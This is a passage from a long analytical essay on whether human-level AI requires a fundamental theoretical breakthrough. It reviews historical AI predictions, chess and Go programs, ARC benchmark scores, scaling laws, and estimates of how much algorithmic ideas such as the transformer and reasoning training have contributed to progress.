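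Critics have since argued for both higher and lower estimates. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects their objections. Cotra counted only the computation in animals' brains and left out the cost of simulating their environment. Simulating it in as much detail as a video game or a weather model would add almost nothing to the total, while simulating every molecule could raise it to $10^{60}$. The selection effect might multiply the total by up to a million. Ahuja and Schmidt used the energy the Earth receives from the Sun to derive an upper limit of $2 \times 10^{40}$, slightly below Cotra's figure. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, gives the evolution estimate as $10^{45}$, although Cotra's own text has $10^{41}$. It argues that the exact number made little difference, and that the report's serious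 mistake was to underestimate how quickly researchers would make training more efficient.

Progress so far has required far fewer than $10^{41}$ operations. By Cotra's figures, training AlphaStar, the StarCraft program, took less computation than all the animals on Earth performed in one second, and a second of evolution would not produce anything that can play StarCraft. One reason for the difference is that training uses more detailed feedback than natural selection does. Selection depends on how many offspring an animal has, which carries very little information about which of its genes helped, whereas backpropagation computes a separate correction for every parameter. Language models also learn from text written by people, whose brains evolution had already produced.

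### Two kinds of understanding

"Understanding" in the third premise could mean understanding the process that produces a mind or understanding the mind that results. Bakewell understood selective breeding well enough to use it, but he had no idea how a sheep's body turned grass into mutton. The people who build LLMs are in a similar position. They wrote the training procedure, though they have only the beginnings of a theory of why it works so well. But nobody chose any of the billions of parameters it produces.

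Interpretability researchers try to work out afterwards what those numbers do. In 2025 a team at Anthropic traced how one of its models added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit, and the model combined the two to get 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, as taught in school. Nobody had programmed either method, and the researchers needed specialized tools to find out which one the model used. Researchers have no comparably complete account of most of what large models do, such as finding a proof or judging the tone of a letter.

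Developers had no theory of translation, conversation or mathematical discovery when they trained systems that do all three. This is strong evidence so far against the claim that people must understand a mind to build it. People do need to understand the learning process to some extent, because somebody had to invent backpropagation and the transformer. But that understanding was practical, like that of Newcomen, who knew how to make his steam engine work and roughly how to improve it.

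Training without understanding may get most of the way to human-level AI, but the remaining abilities, such as learning a job over months, might need a theory, much as vaccines for diseases other than smallpox had to wait for Pasteur. This is possible, but the history gives no general reason to expect it. Developers can measure how well a system learns over months, although each trial is slow, and even a small improvement is useful.

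In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I*, Brooks raises the bleaker possibility that people may not be intelligent enough to ever understand or build an intelligence at their own level, just as other animals presumably can't at theirs. There might well be such a limit on understanding, but it is harder to see why it would apply to building, since natural selection has no intelligence and still produced us.

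## What became of earlier claims that AI needed a fundamental advance

AI's own history offers more direct evidence than analogies with steam engines and atomic bombs. Since the 1960s, critics have named tasks that they thought computers could not do without some new idea, and computers have since done many of them. How they did so suggests how large the missing ideas tend to be.

### Making a claim checkable

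Anyone can check a claim that AI needs a fundamental advance if its author named a task, a date and the methods they expected to fail. McCarthy said that human-level AI needs "fundamental new ideas" but named no smaller task, so only human-level AI itself could refute him. A claim that no program will beat the world chess champion by searching through moves is much easier to check. The critic was wrong if a machine later does the task by the methods they rejected. If the task takes a new method, they were right that something was missing, but readers must still judge how large an advance the new method was.

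Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) show in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* that even a philosophical argument can yield a prediction of this kind. J. R. Lucas argued that Gödel's theorem rules out machine minds, and from this they extract the weaker claim that advanced AI will have trouble with self-reference. They also separate problems that yield to hard work and resources ("grind") from problems that need unexpected ideas ("insight"). That distinction is useful, but it puts new methods in the same category as founding theories, and the question here depends on telling them apart.

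A claim that some task requires a founding theory fails as soon as a machine does the task without one, but nobody can confirm the claim until somebody finds the theory. Nobody has, so the record contains refuted claims and open ones but no confirmed ones, and the tasks machines still can't do may be the ones that need a theory. People also remember critics who wrongly said that computers would never win at chess better than critics who correctly said that a method would fail, which distorts the record further.

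Success at a task can also mislead, because a machine may do the task without the ability that people chose it to test. A critic can fairly reply that the task was a poor test, but a critic who always says this can never be proved wrong. It helps to know whether the critic proposed a harder test before or after a machine passed the easier one.

Forecasters also grade themselves generously. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil published a list of predictions for 2009. Armstrong and colleagues recruited nine volunteers to judge them, and 42% of the verdicts were "true" or "weakly true". A review that Kurzweil commissioned rated 102 of 108 predictions correct.

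### The early optimists

In November 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, forecast that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new mathematical theorem and write music that critics admired. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation paper, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) compared these forecasts with the results so far. The chess program Simon had written with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves.

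Other researchers overrated what they already had. Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby praised one of the program's proofs as something the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. Dreyfus found that historians credit the proof to Pappus, who lived around 300 AD.

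A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, about 40 years after Simon predicted it would take ten. In 1996 a general theorem-proving program settled the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that mathematicians had failed to solve since the 1930s. Both successes came mainly from running search, the kind of method Simon was already using, on far faster machines. His dates were badly wrong, but in these two cases the delay is weak evidence that a large idea was missing.

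The mistaken forecast behind the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name, is better evidence of missing ideas. The organizers, who included McCarthy and Shannon, proposed that ten people working for two months could make a significant advance in at least one of several areas, including language, abstraction and self-improving machines. Armstrong and colleagues argue that, by every ordinary sign of expertise, this was the most reliable forecast available. It failed because the organizers could formally model part of what they understood about thinking and assumed that the rest would follow, when the rest needed different methods.

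Not everyone was so hopeful, and some of the best-known quotations are doubtful. *Life* magazine reported in 1970 that Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and Muehlhauser takes the denial seriously because he found plain errors in the article, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky did write in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation. But in a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 42% expected adult human-level AI to take more than 50 years.

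### Dreyfus and the failure of rules

Dreyfus thought the optimists were repeating the mistake of the alchemists, who distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and concluded they could also make gold. He argued that people can do three things that a step-by-step program can't: keep many possibly relevant facts at the edge of awareness, tell what is essential from what isn't, and leave things ambiguous until a decision forces them to be precise.

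His example was betting on horses. The horse's age and the jockey's record usually matter, but occasionally the jockey's quarrel with the owner or the horse's allergy to goldenrod decides the race. A program that checked every such possibility would never finish, and one with a fixed list would sometimes miss the deciding fact. Language seemed worse to him. The meaning of each word depends on the words around it, so a program that has to settle all the other words before it can settle any one of them can never start.

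Dreyfus sorted tasks into four groups by how well computers could do them, which makes his paper unusually easy to check. He wrote that computers could handle simple association, such as word-by-word translation, and simple formal problems, such as tic-tac-toe, but could make only a little progress on complex formal problems, including chess and Go. For translating natural language in context, answering riddles and recognizing distorted patterns, he listed the kind of program available as "None". He wrote that major progress on these tasks would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the human brain was the only example.

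He was right about the methods of the time. In 1966 an advisory committee found that no machine had translated general scientific text and none was about to, and the American government cancelled its funding for machine translation. Shannon had similarly warned in 1963 that first-rate translation would require some primitive notion of meaning and perhaps "significant innovation".

But Dreyfus was wrong about the machines, because ordinary digital computers now do every task in his "None" group. Muehlhauser points out that by "digital computer" Dreyfus often meant one programmed with the techniques of the 1960s, which makes the error smaller. Still, Dreyfus had considered simulating the brain's physics on a digital computer, and dismissed the idea because nobody knew the equations and solving them would take too long. A trained neural network learns from examples, which is also how people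 learn these tasks according to Dreyfus's own table. It is neither a list of rules nor a physical simulation. In a later essay, Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart treated neural network research as a separate school that took learning as its model of intelligence and used statistics where the other school used logic.

The missing advance was therefore a major new method, which took decades to work well. But researchers did not have to explain how people tolerate ambiguity before training a network that could handle it. Armstrong and colleagues credit Dreyfus with being right for the right reasons and fault him for writing that the limit of what computers could do "may be near".

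Rule-based programs disappointed people again in the 1980s, as some experts had again predicted. Expert systems were making money at the time. One that checked customers' computer orders was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated 40 million dollars a year by 1986. But *Fortune* reported in 1984 that Minsky and Roger Schank thought such systems relied mostly on 20-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had made practical, and that significant advances would require breakthroughs in programming. That same year, senior researchers coined the term "AI winter" for the collapse they feared, which came a few years later.

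McCarthy illustrated the weakness of expert systems with MYCIN, a 1974 program that diagnosed blood infections. Within its limits it did better than practicing doctors, but it had no concept of a patient, a hospital or death, so its users had to supply the common sense. In *The Logic and Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence* (1989), he wrote that the goal of AI "still requires major conceptual advances and is probably far off". This was a good forecast, since adding more rules to expert systems did not lead to general intelligence, and the systems that came much closer more than 30 years later used a different method.

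### Chess and Go

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that good would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. In 1996 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and Hofstadter admitted that chess took less thought than he had supposed. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a full match in May 1997.

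Deep Blue came from 22 years of ordinary engineering on faster chips and better search. McCarthy (1997) complained in *AI as Sport* that programmers had replaced thought with computing power. Human players divide a position into parts, examine only the promising moves, and set aside moves that resemble ones they have already found to be bad. Early chess programs also did the last two, but later ones did not, and so needed many millions of times as much computation as a person. McCarthy proposed tournaments with strict limits on computing, so that a program could win only by playing more intelligently. He also imagined chess on a board four times as wide, where people would play almost as well as before but programs could not search deeply.

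Hofstadter mistakenly treated chess as a sign of general intelligence. His claim about chess was false, but Deep Blue's success did not refute his broader view that general intelligence requires much more than search, because Deep Blue had none of the abilities he thought a champion would need.

McCarthy made a narrower claim about Go, and it turned out to be right. In 2006, in a passage that ChessProgramming.org reproduces as *Template:Quote McCarthy on Alpha-Beta*, he wrote that "The ideas that work for chess are inadequate for go." The numbers explain why. A chess position offers about 40 moves, so looking four moves ahead means examining at most

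$$40^4 \approx 2.6 \text{ million}$$

sequences. An empty Go board offers 361 moves, and the same calculation gives about 17 billion. Judging a Go position is also harder, because counting captured stones says little about who is winning.

Strong Go programs needed two new methods, though neither is a theory of intelligence or even of Go. In 2006, the year of McCarthy's remark, programmers began to use Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates a move by playing out many partly random games from it. This brought programs up to the level of strong amateurs. Ten years later, AlphaGo added two kinds of trained network, one to suggest promising moves and the other to estimate who was winning. The first network let the search ignore most moves, which restored an ability whose absence from chess programs McCarthy had regretted.

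McCarthy had also said that dividing the board into parts was "absolutely necessary" for Go. AlphaGo and its successors may have learned only part of that skill. *The weakness of AI Go programs*, by the programmer Bram Cohen, describes positions in which programs far stronger than any human let a large group of stones get trapped. Players can exploit this weakness to win, and developers have found it very hard to remove. So people may still have an ability at Go that the programs lack.

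### The ARC tests

The software engineer François Chollet designed the ARC tests to avoid Hofstadter's mistake, by measuring how well a system learns something new instead of how well it does one chosen task. According to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he compares skill to driving on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones. The first two versions of the tests are puzzles on colored grids, each with a hidden rule to work out. ARC-AGI-3, which Chollet (2026) introduced in March, has small games without instructions, in which the player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it.

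*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report, states that two people scored 97% and 98% on the first version's private tasks. On the second version, between two and ten people tried each task, and at least two solved it. "Humans can solve 100%" therefore means that some people could solve each task, not that a typical person could solve them all.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
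| May 2025 | o3 | 3% | not yet released |
| March 2026 | Best systems at launch | – | under 1% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% standard, 99.9% adapted |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% standard, 100% adapted |

Most of these scores come from *Results*, a list kept by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the foundation for the 70.3%, and his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives Claude Fable 5.2 a higher standard score of 79%. The rise was abrupt, as GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% when tested in the spring, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

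The standard setup carries forward only the notes the model writes, while the adapted one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepts general settings that every paying developer can use but rejects software built for the test. By that rule, the 100% is a fair score. ARC Prize still thinks a future human-level AI should also be able to pass in the standard setup.

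Chollet had made two claims that these scores can test. He said that scaling up pretraining would not produce the ability to solve new problems, and wrote in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025) that pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". This held up well. GPT-4.5, a very large model without the later training in reasoning, scored 0% on ARC-AGI-2. Progress came from models trained through reinforcement learning to reason at length before they answer, an advance that ARC Prize (2025) ranked with the invention of LLMs. The method was new, but o3 already used it and scored 3%, so the climb from there to 95.8% looks mostly like ordinary engineering.

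ARC Prize also wrote in 2025 that "we still need new ideas to achieve AGI", but the scores are weaker evidence on this claim. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, Chollet said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a true AGI would eventually solve the test because ordinary people can. On that view, passing is a requirement for human-level AI, but ARC Prize said at the launch that a near-perfect score would not prove that an AI had reached that level. It repeats this in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as its reason for not claiming that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most real-life situations do not.

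Chollet was already preparing ARC-AGI-3 in 2025, when leading models scored between 0 and 3% on its predecessor, so it would be unfair to say he changed the test after losing. The foundation does admit it was wrong to expect that, even when AI solved a new game, it would need many more moves than people. In the adapted setup, Astra used fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels.

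The cause of this result is harder to classify. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, all of which are familiar. That suggests ordinary engineering, but companies disclose little about how they train their best models and could be keeping a new method secret. A founding theory would be much harder to hide, and nothing about the model suggests one.

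### Bouchard's six problems

Bouchard's argument about the speed of learning is part of a November 2025 list of six problems that basic research would have to solve before human-level AI was possible: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. Bouchard held that LLMs had made no progress on any of them. The situation has changed a good deal since then, although a year is a short time to judge such a list.

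Generalization has changed the most. Bouchard's example was MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned 57 Atari games but could not play a 58th without more training. ARC-AGI-3 is a similar test, with unfamiliar games that come without instructions, and the best models now solve nearly all of them, partly by building a small model of each game as they play. Astra invented its own shorthand for where objects were, how they moved and what to do next. Zahavy had called for researchers to build world models for an AI to act in, but here the LLM wrote a simple one for itself.

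In the same games, Astra averaged about 52% fewer moves per level than the human baseline, so once trained it can learn some new tasks from less experience than people need. But its training took far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Developers have not found a way for a model to learn language from as little data as a child does, but they have shown that after this training, done once, a model can learn quickly in some settings.

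Hierarchical planning means breaking a task into smaller tasks, and those into smaller ones still. Making a sandwich requires getting bread, which requires walking to the kitchen. When ARC Prize let Astra write and run code, it planned this way in a maze game with guards. It wrote one program to find a route, another for combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols, then checked the predictions against what happened. AI agents that spend a day on a software job also have to plan at several levels. This ability came mostly from reasoning in text, a method that was already in use when the list appeared and that engineers then improved. It did not come from hierarchical reinforcement learning, the research program Bouchard mentioned as a possible solution.

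Reliability has improved without ceasing to be a problem. If an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, and mistakes are independent and nothing corrects them, it completes $n$ steps without error with probability $p^n$. For a job of 100 steps,

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.999^{100} \approx 0.90$$

so a small gain per step can turn a nearly useless agent into a useful one. Something like this may explain a change of mind described in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026). In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy said that making AI agents work would take another decade. Two months later, after trying new coding agents, he said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Ordinary engineering seems to account for most of this improvement. It has not removed the need for people to check the work, and a job in which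 one error in 10,000 is unacceptable remains much harder than one in which the agent can test its output and try again.

Progress on video is less clear. Bouchard objected that predicting every pixel involves too many possibilities to manage. Meta's V-JEPA 2, released five months before the list, avoids this by predicting an abstract summary of what comes next. It learned from more than a million hours of video, and with about 62 hours of additional robot data it could plan simple robot-arm movements, such as moving a cup, in an unfamiliar laboratory. This is a real result from a new method, but it is much narrower than the general knowledge that LLMs get from text.

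Of the six problems, continual learning has changed least. The gap between Astra's 62.7% and 99.9% in September shows how much a model gains when software preserves its reasoning during a task. Developers achieved this better memory by ordinary engineering, but the model's parameters stay the same. Changing them during use is difficult because a network that trains on new material tends to lose some of what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. This problem is the most likely of the six to need an idea that engineers don't yet have. Even so, a procedure that let a network keep learning for years without such losses would be a new method, an advance closer in scale to backpropagation than to the theory of natural selection.

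## How much of AI's progress came from a few large ideas

If AI improved mainly through bigger computers and thousands of small refinements, the remaining improvements could come the same way. But if most of the improvement came from a handful of ideas, progress may stall until somebody has another. Several groups have tried to measure which account is more accurate, and their answers depend heavily on what they compare.

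### Scaling laws

Scaling is the easiest part to measure, because the penalty in text prediction falls very regularly as models grow. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted this formula to the results:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$L$ is the average penalty for each word or piece of a word, $N$ is the number of parameters, and $D$ is the number of these words or pieces in the training data. The second term is the extra penalty from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra penalty from limited data. Both shrink toward zero as $N$ and $D$ grow, which leaves $E$. The fitted constants, reproduced in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), are $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. Training takes about $6ND$ arithmetic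 operations, so making both the model and the data ten times larger requires a hundred times as many operations.

| Parameters | Pieces of text | Operations | Penalty | Typical probability given to the correct next piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ | 2.58 | 7.6% |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | $1.2 \times 10^{22}$ | 2.13 | 11.8% |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ | 1.91 | 14.8% |
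| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.69 | 18.5% |

The first hundredfold increase lowers the penalty by 0.45 and the next by only 0.22. Developers kept paying for such increases because each one also brought new abilities, but the formula doesn't predict which ones. A drop from 2.13 to 1.91 might or might not enable a model to write working programs, and developers can only find out by training the model and testing it.

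The limit of 1.69 measures how unpredictable the text is, so it doesn't correspond to human-level intelligence either. Even a perfect reader can't know exactly what a writer will put next. Gundlach and colleagues treat the limit as a property of the data, and published estimates run from 1.68 to 2.01 depending on the collection of text and the fit. People are far from that limit. In a 2022 experiment by Buck Shlegeris and colleagues, they guessed the next piece of text less well than even a small version of GPT-3. A model can therefore be better than people at predicting text, the task the law describes, and still be unable to do most of their jobs.

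### The Bitter Lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the general case for scaling in "The Bitter Lesson", a short essay from March 2019. He looked back over 70 years of AI and saw the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own knowledge of the subject into their programs, which helped for a while, but then a general method that could use much more computation, either search or learning, overtook those programs. McCarthy had regretted that Deep Blue won by calculation instead of thought. Sutton advised researchers to stop regretting this and work on methods that keep improving as computers get faster.

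Rodney Brooks replied within days that human ingenuity still played a part. Networks that recognize images owed their success partly to convolution, a design people had to invent, which lets a network recognize a cat anywhere in an image. In Brooks's view, researchers had moved their ingenuity from describing cats to designing networks, and the computation was useful only because of the design.

Sutton could accept this, since convolution contains no knowledge of cats. But it is a serious objection to reading his essay as showing that computation is all AI needs. The essay is about which methods succeed, and somebody still has to find them. How much this matters depends on how well the older methods would have worked on the same computers, which researchers can partly measure.

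### Ideas priced in computation

Researchers usually measure an idea in AI by how much computation it saves. If an old method needs three times as much computation as a new one to reach the same score, the new one has a "compute-equivalent gain" of three. They measure algorithmic progress by how quickly the computation needed to reach a given score falls.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) made the best-known estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 and added time to the scaling law, so that a model of a given size behaves each year as if it had a few more parameters and somewhat more data. In the best fit, the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. That compounds to a gain of about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023. The computation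 developers used grew about a millionfold over the same years. Because the two gains multiply, they are fairly compared by their logarithms, which gives computation a little under 60% of the total. A second method of dividing the credit gave computation 60 to 95%.

Ho and colleagues estimated a fairly modest gain from the transformer, a factor of about 7 (with a range from 3 to 46), or nearly two years of normal progress. By these estimates, AI advanced through a steady supply of ideas, and the transformer was only one of the bigger ones.

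However, nobody had observed a 22,000-fold saving directly, and the estimate assumed that every laboratory's methods were equally good at any given time. Anson Ho, the paper's joint first author, later wrote *The least understood driver of AI progress* for Epoch AI, the research group where he works. In it, he reported an argument by the economist Parker Whitfill that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower, and called the argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

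### From LSTMs to transformers

Gundlach and colleagues took a more direct approach and rebuilt the older methods, starting with ablations, which remove one component at a time to measure how much worse the system gets. In a small transformer, they tested the standard improvements of the previous decade, such as better ways to mark a word's position and to adjust the parameters. Most of these improved efficiency less than twofold. The gains also overlapped, so a modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the older kind of network, not the 21.7 times implied by multiplying the individual results. Even allowing for better data and other changes they had not tested, the total gain at this scale was under 100-fold, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

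They then varied the scale. The older network was an LSTM (long short-term memory), a design from 1997 that reads a text one word at a time and carries a running memory forward. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes and fitted a curve to the best results of each, with $C$ as the number of operations:

$$L_{\text{transformer}} = 1.9 + 86.2\,C^{-0.093} \qquad L_{\text{LSTM}} = 1.9 + 39.7\,C^{-0.067}$$

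The transformer's larger exponent means that its penalty falls faster. By these fits, each tenfold increase in computation makes its advantage about 2.4 times as large. The advantage was 7.9 at one level of performance in the experiments and 29 at a better one, and the fitted curves put it at about 77 for the budgets of 2017. Extending them to a typical large budget of 2023 gives these gains:

| Change | Gain | Share of the total (by logarithm) |
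|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

Hoffmann's scaling law changed the balance between model size and training data. In 2020 OpenAI researchers had advised developers to spend most of any extra computation on larger models, but the DeepMind team showed that the data should grow as fast as the model. This was a valuable correction to the training method, but hardly a new idea about intelligence.

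A single idea, the transformer, may account for most of what looked like a steady supply of ideas, because it became more valuable as computing power grew. Gundlach and colleagues show that the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. A series of ever-larger transformers of one modern type appears to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but remains a constant two times as efficient when compared with ordinary transformers.

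The total of 3,360 is very uncertain. It is extrapolated by about five orders of magnitude from experiments that ran for three days on eight graphics chips. The paper's first version gave 6,930. Changing the difference between the two exponents by a quarter can lower the total to 485 or raise it to 35,860, even if the curves still match the experiments at the small end. Engineers have also spent far more time learning to scale transformers than LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might close some of the gap. The uneven distribution is more reliable than the total, because the two large changes account for most of it in every version of the calculation. But the distribution covers only the changes that Gundlach and colleagues counted, which exclude most work on data and everything after pretraining.

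### What small improvements add

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined each year's published training recipe from 2019 to 2025 with each year's public text collections, and trained small models on the combinations. Better data gave a gain of 12 and better recipes a gain of 3.7. In 2019 the standard public collection held web pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to and voted for. By 2025 developers were using one model to select the pages most likely to improve another. This work on data is ordinary engineering, and at this scale it achieved more than all the changes to the models since GPT-2. But every recipe in the comparison was a transformer, so the study doesn't measure how much the transformer itself contributed. Patel and Han also think the newer recipes were mainly valuable for keeping very large training runs from breaking down, which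 small models can't test.

The most detailed record of small improvements comes from a public contest whose organizers document every winning entry. Entrants compete to train a network the size of the smallest GPT-2 on eight chips, and the winner is the one that reaches a loss (a measure of prediction error) of 3.28 in the shortest time. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Gundlach found a gain of about 1.6 times a year, mostly from entries that beat the previous record by a little. That compounds to roughly 30 times over seven years. Some of the techniques work only at one size of model, so the gain for large models may be smaller.

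Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied the scores of 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025 on a broad multiple-choice exam. They attribute 80 to 90% of the performance of the best models to the amount of computation. That amount rose about 5,000-fold, while improvements shared across the industry reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.5. These results may be consistent with the finding about LSTMs, because nearly all modern LLMs use the transformer. If the transformer gains more from extra computation than its predecessor did, a comparison among transformers will count the whole improvement as an effect of computation. Sutton and Brooks could both cite these figures, because most of the improvement came from computation, but it depended on a design invented a few years earlier.

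Estimates of the overall rate of efficiency gains still differ widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives gains of 2 to 6 times a year, while the computation used for the largest models grows fivefold annually. Ho's best guess has risen to about 10 times a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates 16 to 60 times by tracking the model that reached each level of performance with the least training computation. This method also counts small models that learned from the output of larger ones, which makes the small models' training appear to need very little computation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, treats the rate as the largest unknown in forecasting whether AI research could speed itself up. He adds that some of the easiest gains, such as removing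 duplicate text, have already been made.

The small improvements are real, but there is little sign that they produced the largest gains by themselves. Steven Byrnes, who works outside the AI labs, reaches a similar view in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* (2026). He thinks that, apart from the transformer and its correct tuning, changes to the core learning method since 2018 have probably improved efficiency less than tenfold. However, the division between large and small ideas isn't fixed. Gundlach and colleagues estimated only a twofold gain from the "mixture of experts", a design in which each word passes through only some parts of a network. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies that estimated sevenfold and 20-fold gains, and in both the gain grows with scale.

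### Reasoning models

These measurements mainly concern pretraining, but the biggest recent change was in the training that follows it. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model. Its developers took an LLM that could already write out the steps of a solution and applied reinforcement learning to those steps. Models trained this way learn to check their work and to try another approach when one fails. They can also use more computation on harder questions.

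Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) measured the advance by plotting the scores of OpenAI's earlier models against their pretraining computation. It then extended the curve to estimate how much computation GPT-4o, probably o1's predecessor, would have needed to match o1. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the estimate was about nine times as much, although the new training had probably added less than 20% to the cost. Estimates for other tests and models ranged from 1 to 100 times and centered on 10. In the one case where Epoch could separate the causes, about half the gain came from letting the model think for longer, which takes extra computation every time someone uses it. About a tenth of the tests showed no benefit, including one on identifying where a photograph was taken.

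Progress as a whole also sped up. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best models improved by about 8 points a year before April 2024 on an index that combines many tests, and by about 15 points a year afterward. The timing roughly fits the arrival of reasoning models, though laboratories changed other things in the same period.

All the ingredients of o1 already existed. Reinforcement learning of this general kind dates from the early 1990s, AlphaGo had used it in 2016, and in 2022 researchers at Google had shown that LLMs solve more problems when they write out their steps. The transformer also combined existing parts, including attention, which came from a 2014 paper on machine translation. More importantly, the combination in o1 opened a new line of engineering. Developers now build large collections of tasks with checkable answers, and they have used the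 same approach to train agents that work for hours. That makes it a new method, about as large an advance as the transformer by the rough measure of computation saved on these tests.

Its timing suggests that scale had more to do with it than inspiration. Ho thinks reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. Reinforcement learning needs some successes to reinforce. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 tries, the chance of at least one success in 64 tries is

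$$1 - 0.9999^{64} \approx 0.6\%$$

and training has almost nothing to work with. If the model succeeds once in ten tries, the chance is 99.9%. This is a threshold somewhat like that of a nuclear chain reaction. Developers didn't need a theory to cross it, because they had already built larger models for other reasons.

Forethought's essay extends the point to other ideas whose value grows with scale. If nobody had invented the transformer in 2017, even a clumsy version would now beat an LSTM by perhaps a factor of 100, and researchers would be very likely to notice. This weakens the premise that nobody can schedule the discoveries AI needs, since some become easier to make as computing power grows. But this applies only to ideas researchers would think to try, which might not include a missing principle of intelligence.

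### How large the largest ideas were

The growth of computation gives a rough yardstick. Gundlach and colleagues take the budgets of notable models to have grown by a factor of 4.1 a year. At that rate the transformer's gain of 352 is worth

$$\frac{\ln 352}{\ln 4.1} \approx 4.2 \text{ years}$$

of growth, and the tenfold gain from reasoning training is worth about a year and eight months. Ideas of this size matter a great deal, especially to a company whose rival has them first. Without them, developers would have needed several more years of growth in computing, or would have run out of money and chips first.

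An idea has a compute-equivalent gain only if the old method could have reached the same result with enough compute. If LSTMs could not gain some ability at any size, the gain from a network that had it would be infinite, and no fitted curve would show this. Byrnes lists several advances that he thinks efficiency figures miss, including training on people's judgments, handling images and sound, and using tools. A founding theory might not appear in these figures either, so one has to look for it by other means.

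None of these advances meets the criteria for a founding theory. Reasoning training is a procedure, like backpropagation, and its success doesn't explain why writing out steps helps a network or a person to think. The scaling laws come closer because they cover a very wide range of models with a few constants and raised new questions, such as how to divide a budget between parameters and data. They also helped overturn the common expectation that making networks larger would soon stop improving results. But they describe a regularity without explaining it, as Kepler's ellipses did, and they concern the prediction of text, which is only part of what a mind does.

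Gundlach and colleagues suggest that future progress may depend on fundamentally new designs, because refinements to the existing design have added so little. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, likewise expects a new "age of research" after the age of scaling, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). If they are right, more scaling and tuning won't be enough. But the record gives no reason to think the next idea must be larger than the earlier ones. Eight Google researchers working on machine translation developed the transformer, and reasoning training followed seven years later.

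## Whether AI systems can make such discoveries themselves

Whether an AI could make a discovery like Newton's is a separate question from whether people need such a discovery to build human-level AI. The first question affects the second only if human-level AI has to match humanity's greatest discoverers. Almost nobody has ever founded a science, so an AI could do everything a typical person can and still never come close to founding one.

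### Whom the machine has to match

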